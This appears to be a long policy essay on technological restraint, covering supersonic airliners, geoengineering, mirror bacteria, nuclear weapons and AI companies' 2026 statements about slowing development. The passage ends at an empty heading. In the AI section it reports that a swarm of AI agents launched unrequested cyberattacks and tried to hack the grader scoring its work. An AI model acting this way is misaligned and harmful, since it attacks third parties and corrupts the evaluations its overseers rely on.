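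A supersonic aircraft drags a shock wave behind it, which people on the ground hear as a loud boom. To find out whether they would get used to it, the FAA arranged 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, up to eight a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Opponents of the federal programme to build a supersonic airliner also attacked its cost, and by 1971 some scientists feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. On 24 March that year the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, although President Nixon wanted the aircraft.

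Congress withdrew a subsidy for Boeing's supersonic airliner but did not prohibit the aircraft. Boeing was free to continue with its own money and chose not to, which suggests that the aircraft was a poor investment without the subsidy. In 1973 the FAA did prohibit one use of the technology, by barring civil aircraft, including foreign ones, from flying faster than sound over American land.

The Europeans and the Soviets built supersonic airliners, as supporters of the American programme had predicted, but gained little from them. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers, and taxpayers in the two countries bore nearly all of the development cost. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers on just 55 flights. The United States kept its lead in ordinary airliners, so it lost very little by not building a supersonic one. We can't tell how Concorde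 would have done if it had been free to cross America at full speed, but it also burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and the 1973 oil crisis made fuel much more expensive. No supersonic airliner has been in service since Concorde retired in 2003.

Engineers have since weakened the original case for the American ban. In January 2025 the company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. If an aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. NASA's X-59, which has a long nose designed to soften the boom to a thump, made its first flight that October.

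In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with noise limits. This reverses the 1973 policy but keeps its main purpose of limiting noise. The old rule banned supersonic flight however quiet the aircraft, while the new limits would ban only the noise that residents of Oklahoma City had complained about. The change would not reduce the cost. Boom still had to pay to develop its full-size airliner, and in December 2025 it announced that it would help fund this with profits from selling a version of its engine to generate electricity for AI data centres.

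### Solar geoengineering

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. Solar geoengineering would imitate this by deliberately spreading reflective particles. It is attractive mainly because it is cheap. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year during its first 15 years, which dozens of countries could afford. But it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air and might shift rainfall, and if it ended suddenly, the suppressed warming would return within years.

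Frank Keutsch, David Keith and other scientists at Harvard designed an experiment called SCoPEx to study how such particles behave. A balloon some 20 kilometres up would release up to about two kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, then fly back through the plume to take measurements. Harvard set up an independent committee to advise on whether and how to proceed.

The team planned a first flight from northern Sweden for June 2021 that would test the equipment and release nothing. That February the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups objected in a letter that nobody had consulted them, and that a technology with such serious risks could give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the team agreed. SCoPEx never flew,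 and in March 2024 Harvard announced that it had ended the project.

The opponents objected to where the research might lead and to having no say in it. Hardly anyone thought that two kilograms of chalk would hurt them, let alone a balloon that released nothing, so more evidence of the experiment's safety would not have addressed their objections. Supporters replied that governments may one day be desperate enough to try geoengineering and should know beforehand what it would do. Both sides may be right, since small experiments can reveal unexpected dangers and can also make a technology seem more normal.

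Harvard's decision to abandon its experiment did not stop others from pursuing the technology. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking permission, and began selling "cooling credits". The Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and in April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's flights. Stardust, a much better-funded company, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which it said it would release only at the request of governments. In May 2025 Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme of about £57 million that included several small outdoor experiments.

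Some governments have moved to ban geoengineering. Tennessee outlawed it in 2024. Florida did so in 2025, making it a felony to release substances to alter the weather or the amount of sunlight. Many supporters of these laws believed a conspiracy theory that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical sprays. These bans may be popular, but they rest partly on that false belief, and no state can control what its neighbours put into the stratosphere.

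There isn't much evidence that the careful scientists at Harvard left the field to less scrupulous people by holding back, although the order of events fits. The founder of Make Sunsets said that a science-fiction novel had helped to inspire him, and Stardust's investors were interested in a product, which SCoPEx was never going to supply. So far nobody has released enough material to cool the planet measurably, which may be because governments are wary or because none of them yet wants the technology badly enough.

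### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form; all known organisms, for example, have right-handed DNA. If scientists could build a bacterium with every such molecule reversed, it should work like an ordinary one. But immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics might not work against it.

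Scientists warned of some of this as early as 1992, but many still saw a mirror cell as an interesting challenge. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to design and build one, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, belonged to the American group, but she and others changed their minds as they examined the risks.

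In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across the world, and that no containment would be reliable enough. They asked researchers not to try to make such organisms and funders not to pay for it. As quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, they would reconsider only if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The proposal is formally a pause, but it has no end date, so it amounts to abandonment unless such evidence emerges.

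There is little incentive to build mirror bacteria. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, write that their clearest use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines. Such molecules last longer in the body because its enzymes cannot easily break them down. But chemists can already make them without living cells. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria, and thought that success was probably more than ten years away, though $500 million to $1 billion and a concerted effort might bring it sooner.

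This makes mirror life a weak test of willpower, since the scientists who gave it up lost an ambitious project and some grant money, but not an industry. It is a better example of a change in reasons. Adamala and her colleagues had wanted to build a mirror cell, but after looking closely at the case against it, they no longer did. They also acted while the technology was still easy to stop. As David Collingridge's dilemma would predict, the harm was still uncertain at that stage. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in London, has proposed laboratory experiments that could test this without bringing anyone closer to building a mirror cell.

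Support for the warning has grown since 2024. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Participants at a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

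People who were not involved in the warning are less united. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) surveyed people who work in research and its oversight. Of the respondents, 27% thought governments should already prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% were against this and 42% were unsure. More than a third did not know how risky mirror life would be, so some of this hesitation may come from unfamiliarity. Still, the officials and scientists who would have to apply a ban may find the need for it less obvious than those who issued the warning do.

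The first firm rule came from the American government. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for dangerous changes to biological agents, including the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who get such results by accident must stop at once and report them within 24 hours, and those who don't can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and it prohibits research done purely on computers only if a foreign body on a government list takes part. The government acknowledges in a footnote that only a new law could stop all such research by Americans.

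Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules on dangerous pathogens, thought the policy's wording was so vague that it could prove too loose or too strict. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported his comments in September in *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), and added that no government had yet banned research on mirror life by law.

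A law would have to specify which earlier steps to forbid, and biologists disagree about that. The dispute centres on the ribosome, the structure in every cell that builds proteins. A working mirror ribosome would let companies make mirror proteins for medicines cheaply in a test tube, but would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, but he says he could accept one that was never put into a cell. Others fear that banning mirror ribosomes would hold back useful medicines. Scientists found it easy to give up mirror bacteria because few of them wanted to make any, but many want mirror ribosomes and may find those much harder to give up.

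## What made restraint possible, and how strong is the evidence?

A dozen well-known cases can't show how common restraint is, because people who say that technology can be stopped tend to choose cases that support their argument. Two research projects have tried to collect cases more systematically.

Matthijs Maas compiled the longer list, which he described in online comments as having about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. He recorded whether each party held back by its own decision, by agreement with others, or because outsiders forced it to. He also gave what he called subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons might carry over to AGI.

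Maas's examples in Verfassungsblog are very mixed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. But Maas also includes English investors who avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and weavers who did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. He lists these as delays rather than deliberate refusals, and a count of 160 that includes both is weak evidence of how often people refuse.

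AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, used a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. By October 2023, its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases the group had investigated and eleven it had not.

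| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic |

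Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concluded that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support those norms. He also found that scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well.

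The main weakness, which Korzekwa acknowledged, is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. An earlier vaccine would have been very valuable to the world, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have charged more for it. Korzekwa could not say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If most of that value was a public benefit that no company could sell, we can learn little from these cases about companies that expect to get rich.

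### Missing cases and unpromising ones

Maas thinks lists like his undercount restraint. People notice new weapons and remember the treaties that failed to stop them, but an unbuilt machine leaves at most a few documents, some of them secret. Historians may also wrongly assume that the cancelled projects they do find would have failed anyway.

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that many of the listed technologies were simply unpromising. Maas himself cites cost as one reason for the end of nuclear-powered aircraft. Both sides can be right about particular cases, but the missing records don't support either side. Engineers often discard bad ideas without writing much down, so the unrecorded cases, however many there are, could be mostly bad ideas.

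Neither project counted the times when people tried to stop a technology and failed. Suppose that 40 of Maas's 160 cases turned out to be real restraint. If people had made 50 serious attempts in all, 80% would have succeeded, but if they had made 400, 10% would have. Nobody knows the real figures. Maas's list is good evidence against the claim that people always build what they can, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely its own attempt is to work.

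### Electric cars

Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The more common explanation is that early batteries were too poor for electric cars to compete.

*The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) tested that explanation with data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models made between 1895 and 1942. Taalbi and Nielsen explained in Scientific American that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for performance, and that in the 1910s the average electric car could go about 90 miles on a charge. They concluded that the main obstacle was that too few people had access to electricity. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) reports their estimate that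 electric cars might have taken 68–79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

That estimate depends on a model of a history that never happened, but the study does make it harder to believe that petrol cars were bound to win. Electric cars are still not a case of restraint, because they lost out when customers bought other cars, not because anyone with the power to build them decided that the world would be better off without them.

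### Japan's guns

Japanese armies used guns in large numbers during the civil wars of the sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that after 1637 Japan gave them up almost completely for more than 200 years and went back to the sword. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, he offered this as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove that technology can be controlled.

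The larger problem is that the Japanese did not give up their guns. In *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018), Enomoto explains that Japanese historians have been rejecting Perrin's account since the 1980s, while writers in English have kept repeating it. The villages on Shiiba mountain had 955 households and 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 they had 586 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. An order of 1588 did tell villagers to hand over their weapons, but its main purpose was to stop them carrying swords, which were a mark of the warrior class. After an uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned the guns in 1639.

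People mostly stopped shooting at each other. Villagers used guns to kill or frighten the boar and deer that ate their crops. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, even during protests over taxes. In 1610, the government also threatened to destroy any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water.

Perrin may have been partly right about production. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy (2021), quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth, who argues that the government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year around 1700. The government also paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to sell any without permission. But demand would have fallen anyway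 once the wars were over. Maas's list includes a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban", an example of why its entries need checking.

### A test for restraint

The definition of technological restraint needs to be more precise to serve as a test. A technology counts as feasible if competent people expected to be able to build it within some years, or if someone elsewhere did build it. It counts as wanted if someone with money or authority asked for it. Those who held back must have had some reason besides expecting the technology to fail. The refusal must also have lasted long enough to make a difference, which might mean decades for a weapon but only months for a safety review.

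The table applies this test to the weapons and civilian technologies that states, scientists and companies have held back. It includes the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example of restraint failing.

| Case | Main reason | Who had to agree | How others could check | How long it held | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear weapons | The bomb would make Sweden less safe | Government and parliament | Treaty inspectors | Since 1968 | Yes |
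| South African nuclear weapons | No longer needed, and harmful to foreign relations | The president | Treaty inspectors | Since 1989 | Yes |
| American biological weapons | Little military value, and others might copy them | The president | No inspectors | Since 1969 | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | Treaty promise | Soviet leaders | No inspectors | Broken within about two years | No, nobody stopped |
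| Blinding lasers | Cruel, and little use | Many governments | No inspectors | Since 1995 | Yes, though few armies wanted them much |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Possible danger to health | Scientists in the field | No formal check | Seven months | Yes, as a pause |
| Human cloning | Unsafe, and widely thought wrong | Governments and scientists | National laws | Since 1997 | Partly, since few people wanted it |
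| Editing embryos for pregnancy | Unsafe, and no public agreement | Governments, scientists and clinics | National laws | Broken in 2018, mostly kept since | Partly |
| Boeing's supersonic airliner | Cost and noise | Congress | Public budget | Since 1971 | Doubtful, since it was a poor investment |
| Civil supersonic flight over the United States | Noise | The aviation regulator | People below could hear the boom | From 1973 until a 2025 order to repeal the ban | Yes, as a limit on use |
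| Harvard's geoengineering experiment | No consultation, and fear of where it would lead | The research team | The flight would have been public | Postponed in 2021, ended in 2024 | Yes for the experiment, no for the technology |
| Mirror bacteria | Might cause lethal infections worldwide | A small group of scientists and their funders | Funding rules | Since 2024 | Too early to say |

In the three clearest cases, a single government decided to give up a weapon or not build one, and no rival had to agree. These cases are encouraging for anyone trying to persuade one government, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals who each want a technology can give it up together. The ban on blinding lasers is the best example of many states agreeing, and those states gave up little.

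### How many can build it, and can anyone check?

People who study these cases mention eight conditions that seem to help. A dozen cases aren't enough to measure how much each one matters, because eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. But we can look for cases where people held back even though a condition was absent, and cases where they went ahead even though it was present.

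Restraint is easier when few people can build a technology, because fewer people need persuading. A warning from 38 scientists could change plans for mirror bacteria because few people knew how to start making them. Maas adds that it also helps when a single institution controls the whole line of work. But the hydrogen bomb is a strong counterexample, because only two countries were in a position to build it in 1950 and both did. Human cloning is a counterexample of the opposite kind, since scientists in many countries might have attempted it and nobody has shown that anyone succeeded.

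A chokepoint, meaning an input that few suppliers control, lets a government limit a technology without persuading everyone who wants it. The standard example is bomb-grade uranium and plutonium, which take a huge industrial effort to make. Hanford, the American plutonium site, had 45,000 construction workers at its peak. Research money worked similarly for recombinant DNA, since American universities depended on NIH funding. But a chokepoint can fail, as when South Africa lost its American reactor fuel and responded by enriching uranium itself. Restraint can also happen without one, since the United States gave up biological weapons even though germs are fairly easy to grow.

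Verification matters more when a party would like to cheat or fears that a rival will. The recombinant DNA moratorium, the ban on blinding lasers and Nixon's renunciation all held without inspections, but hardly anyone expected to gain much by cheating in those cases. South Africa behaved differently under a treaty with inspectors than under one without them, which suggests that inspections can help. They don't always work, however. Iraq belonged to the nuclear treaty and admitted inspectors during the 1980s while secretly trying to build a bomb.

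### What people have to give up

States find it easiest to renounce weapons of modest military value, such as blinding lasers. But Sweden and South Africa gave up nuclear weapons, which most governments consider the most powerful of all. Military value is also hard to separate from the decision to renounce a weapon, because officials often judge how useful it is while debating whether to keep it.

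For civilian technologies, the equivalent question is how much profit a builder could make. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a project needed many steps, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell along the way. Mirror bacteria fit this description now. If companies start selling medicines made with mirror ribosomes, they will have a reason to pay for the intermediate steps toward mirror bacteria.

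It is easier to refuse a technology when there is a substitute for it. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States still had nuclear weapons. Sweden decided against nuclear weapons believing it had American protection, and infertile couples could use ordinary fertility treatment instead of cloning. AI Impacts also lists chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as a plausible case that it has not investigated. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and it helped that chemical companies could develop other gases to sell. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and built biological weapons anyway. The biologists who paused in 1974 had no substitute for the experiments they postponed, but they were giving them up for only a few months.

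### Norms, shocks and campaigns

Korzekwa gives the most weight to norms. He suspects that if Pfizer had ignored the regulators and infected volunteers with COVID-19 to test its vaccine sooner, the disgrace would have hurt the company more than any fine. Norms can also be local. Italy banned nuclear power while France built a great deal of it.

He names Soviet biological weapons as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. He Jiankui's experiment on embryos is another counterexample. Norms within a small profession can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. It is also hard to measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If nobody clones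 a human, the reason may be a strong norm against it, or it may be that hardly anyone wants to.

Shocking events seem to have done a lot to limit nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. In medicine, opponents of deliberately infecting volunteers still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events create opposition or mainly give existing opponents something memorable to cite.

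A shock can also encourage people to build. The bombing of Hiroshima led to proposals for international control, but it also prompted Sweden's first inquiries into nuclear weapons and helped turn a modest Soviet research effort into a crash programme. But the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life acted before anything had gone wrong.

In most of the civilian cases, an organised group kept pressing for restraint. Environmental groups and the Saami Council opposed the Harvard balloon, and local protesters fought a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California until its owner cancelled it in 1964. Sweden's Social Democratic women campaigned against nuclear weapons. South Africa's bomb was so secret that nobody outside the government could campaign against it, and de Klerk gave it up anyway. Campaigns don't always succeed, since peace movements protested against American and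 Soviet nuclear weapons for decades and the United States and Russia still have thousands.

The absence of organised opposition to restraint may matter as much. No large industry depended on blinding lasers when governments banned them, and Japan's rulers paid gunsmiths even when they made no guns. Companies that already sell a product have staff, investors and customers who will defend it, which is one reason Maas expects restraint to be harder for AI.

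None of the eight conditions was present in every success, and none guaranteed success. They may still make restraint more likely, particularly in combination. Several applied to blinding lasers, which had modest value and good substitutes, provoked widespread disgust, and faced a campaign organised by the Red Cross.

### Can people uninvent a technology?

All these conditions concern the decision to stop. Once made, that decision may last longer because people who stop making a thing gradually forget how. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, both at the University of Edinburgh, made this argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, against the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

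MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, in the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down, so it survives in libraries. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle, and they learn it from one another or by trial and error. If designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, and everyone who has it dies without training a successor, later builders would have to reinvent the bomb with only the documents to help. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a gap of about two generations might be enough.

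MacKenzie and Spinardi supported this with the history of the first bombs in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicist Eugene Wigner told Teller that designing a bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. Early plans for Los Alamos allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the original, also took longer than the Americans.

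MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgement and considered a predicted yield within 25% of the measured one pretty good. Some recalled that during a voluntary halt to testing, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, younger designers came to trust the computer's answers too much as older colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

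This is good evidence that skill matters, but it doesn't show how quickly a country would lose that skill or how long relearning it would take. Many designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, though colleagues who favoured a ban agreed that it was important. The slow Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own plutonium, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from design work.

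MacKenzie and Spinardi add three cautions. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which is a great help. They could learn related skills from nuclear power stations or from work on conventional explosives. And they might settle for a crude bomb, which could take much less skill, especially if they could buy or steal the uranium. Iraq's experience suggests that equipment alone isn't enough. The country bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but by 1991 it still had no finished design, partly because it lacked skilled people.

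Even a partial loss of skill could make restraint more stable. If rebuilding a bomb takes years of experiments, other governments have years to notice. Losing tacit knowledge would therefore make verification easier, since inspectors are more likely to catch a long project than a short one. Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that states can make disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including its institutions and skills as well as its materials.

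Something similar can happen to a technology that people only restrict. Korzekwa notes that nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. The high cost then became another reason not to build. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that might show that it is.

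Restraint can also become harder to maintain over time. Skills fade only if people stop practising them, and work in neighbouring fields may preserve them or make them unnecessary. For example, the parts of a mirror bacterium are getting easier to make. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

South Africa shows both effects. An engineer who was 30 when de Klerk ended the bomb programme in 1989 is now 67, and within a few decades nobody who worked on it will be left to teach others. But the country still has much of its highly enriched uranium, which will stay usable for far longer.

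## What have AI developers said and done about slowing down?

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so fewer companies would have to sign an agreement to slow down than in most industries. During 2026 most of their leaders said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. Their companies' later actions give some evidence of whether they lacked reasons, will or a way to coordinate.

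### How Amodei's position changed

In January Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He meant the whole ordeal of learning to live with powerful AI. He said separately that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. As Lawfare notes, he advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", and only where markets fail, for example because companies face a collective action problem.

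By June, Anthropic's CEO had gone further and asked the government to make companies test their models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he and 1,170 other employees of frontier companies, which train the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They explained that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

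They were asking for the option of slowing down later. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its science, all of whom have far more influence over the pace of AI than an ordinary engineer. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". "Willing" is the right word if David Estlund is correct that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

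Many people in the industry, then, think they face a coordination failure. They may be right, but this explanation is also comfortable, because it lets someone favour a slower pace without slowing down. We also don't know how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

On 12 September, Amodei dropped his January objection to slowing down AI but kept his objection to stopping it. His first reason for the change was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unasked, including on the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its work.

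The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, which might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

Amodei says new evidence changed his mind. Public pressure is another possible explanation, because the essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn an enormous audience and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But Amodei had already partly changed his position in June and July, before Coxon resigned, so pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

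### Who agreed and who didn't

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the reactions. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. A few days earlier, OpenAI had promised to support international arrangements for deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

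If these executives meant what they wrote, their situation is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, though a company that planned to cheat would have written the same. To make promises easier to trust, Musk had suggested letting competitors examine each new model for a week or two before its release, because they have an incentive to find one another's faults. But they would also learn how far behind they were, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, this knowledge often makes teams less careful.

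Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every laboratory already has the ability, as well as "the responsibility and incentive", to train its models at a safe pace, and that companies face large legal liabilities if they cause harm. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also wanted each company to set its own pace, and said that market forces made new laws unnecessary.

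David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told them to ask for nothing in return for slowing down, and he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

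Sacks was right that any one company could slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) made the same point about the leading AI start-ups, and Altman conceded that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. But Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination among rivals are legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what they may agree to. Sacks therefore had a good answer to any company that blamed Washington for its own speed, but not to one that would slow down further only if its rivals did too.

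Zuckerberg and Sacks both expect liability to make companies careful. It probably does for ordinary harms, but a company can't pay more than it is worth, and a disaster on the scale Amodei describes could cost far more than that. Zuckerberg's view also implies that companies have no coordination problem, because each already has enough reason to go at a safe speed. If he is right, a company that goes too fast has misjudged its own interests. He and Amodei disagree about the facts, and more courage wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

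If Zuckerberg thinks the danger is small, he may be in Deadlock, and assurances about his rivals won't change his mind. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg, as chief executive, sets the company's policy.

Others accepted the aim but objected to who was leading the effort. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but said that "a handful of entities" must not control it. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise any that hindered the company. He thinks Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather have regulators hold the companies responsible for the harm they cause, as Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has urged.

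### Evaluators and share sales

In September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops at Anthropic. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI made the same commitment. In November, Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

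Evaluators could let rivals verify that a company had slowed down, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. This is therefore a sensible first step for a company that thinks coordination is the problem, but it would also suit one that wanted to look responsible without giving up much.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei modeled them on bank supervisors, who are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf says he keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs. If they instead earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he says, their money will come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the scheme to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with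 Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop. Amodei has since answered part of this objection by proposing that the law require evaluators at every frontier company.

OpenAI said it would hold off on selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share.

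Selling shares can speed up research indirectly by paying for more computing power, and it gives a company shareholders who may punish it for slowing down later. OpenAI's delay might therefore make restraint easier. But the delay is poor evidence of the company's motives, because Anthropic was beating OpenAI commercially at the time, and a company that has fallen behind may have good financial reasons to wait. Someone who thinks Amodei is weak-willed can point to Anthropic's share sale, but he could also have gone ahead because he believed that a careful company needs money to stay in front, which may be bad reasoning but isn't weakness of will.

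### Twice as fast

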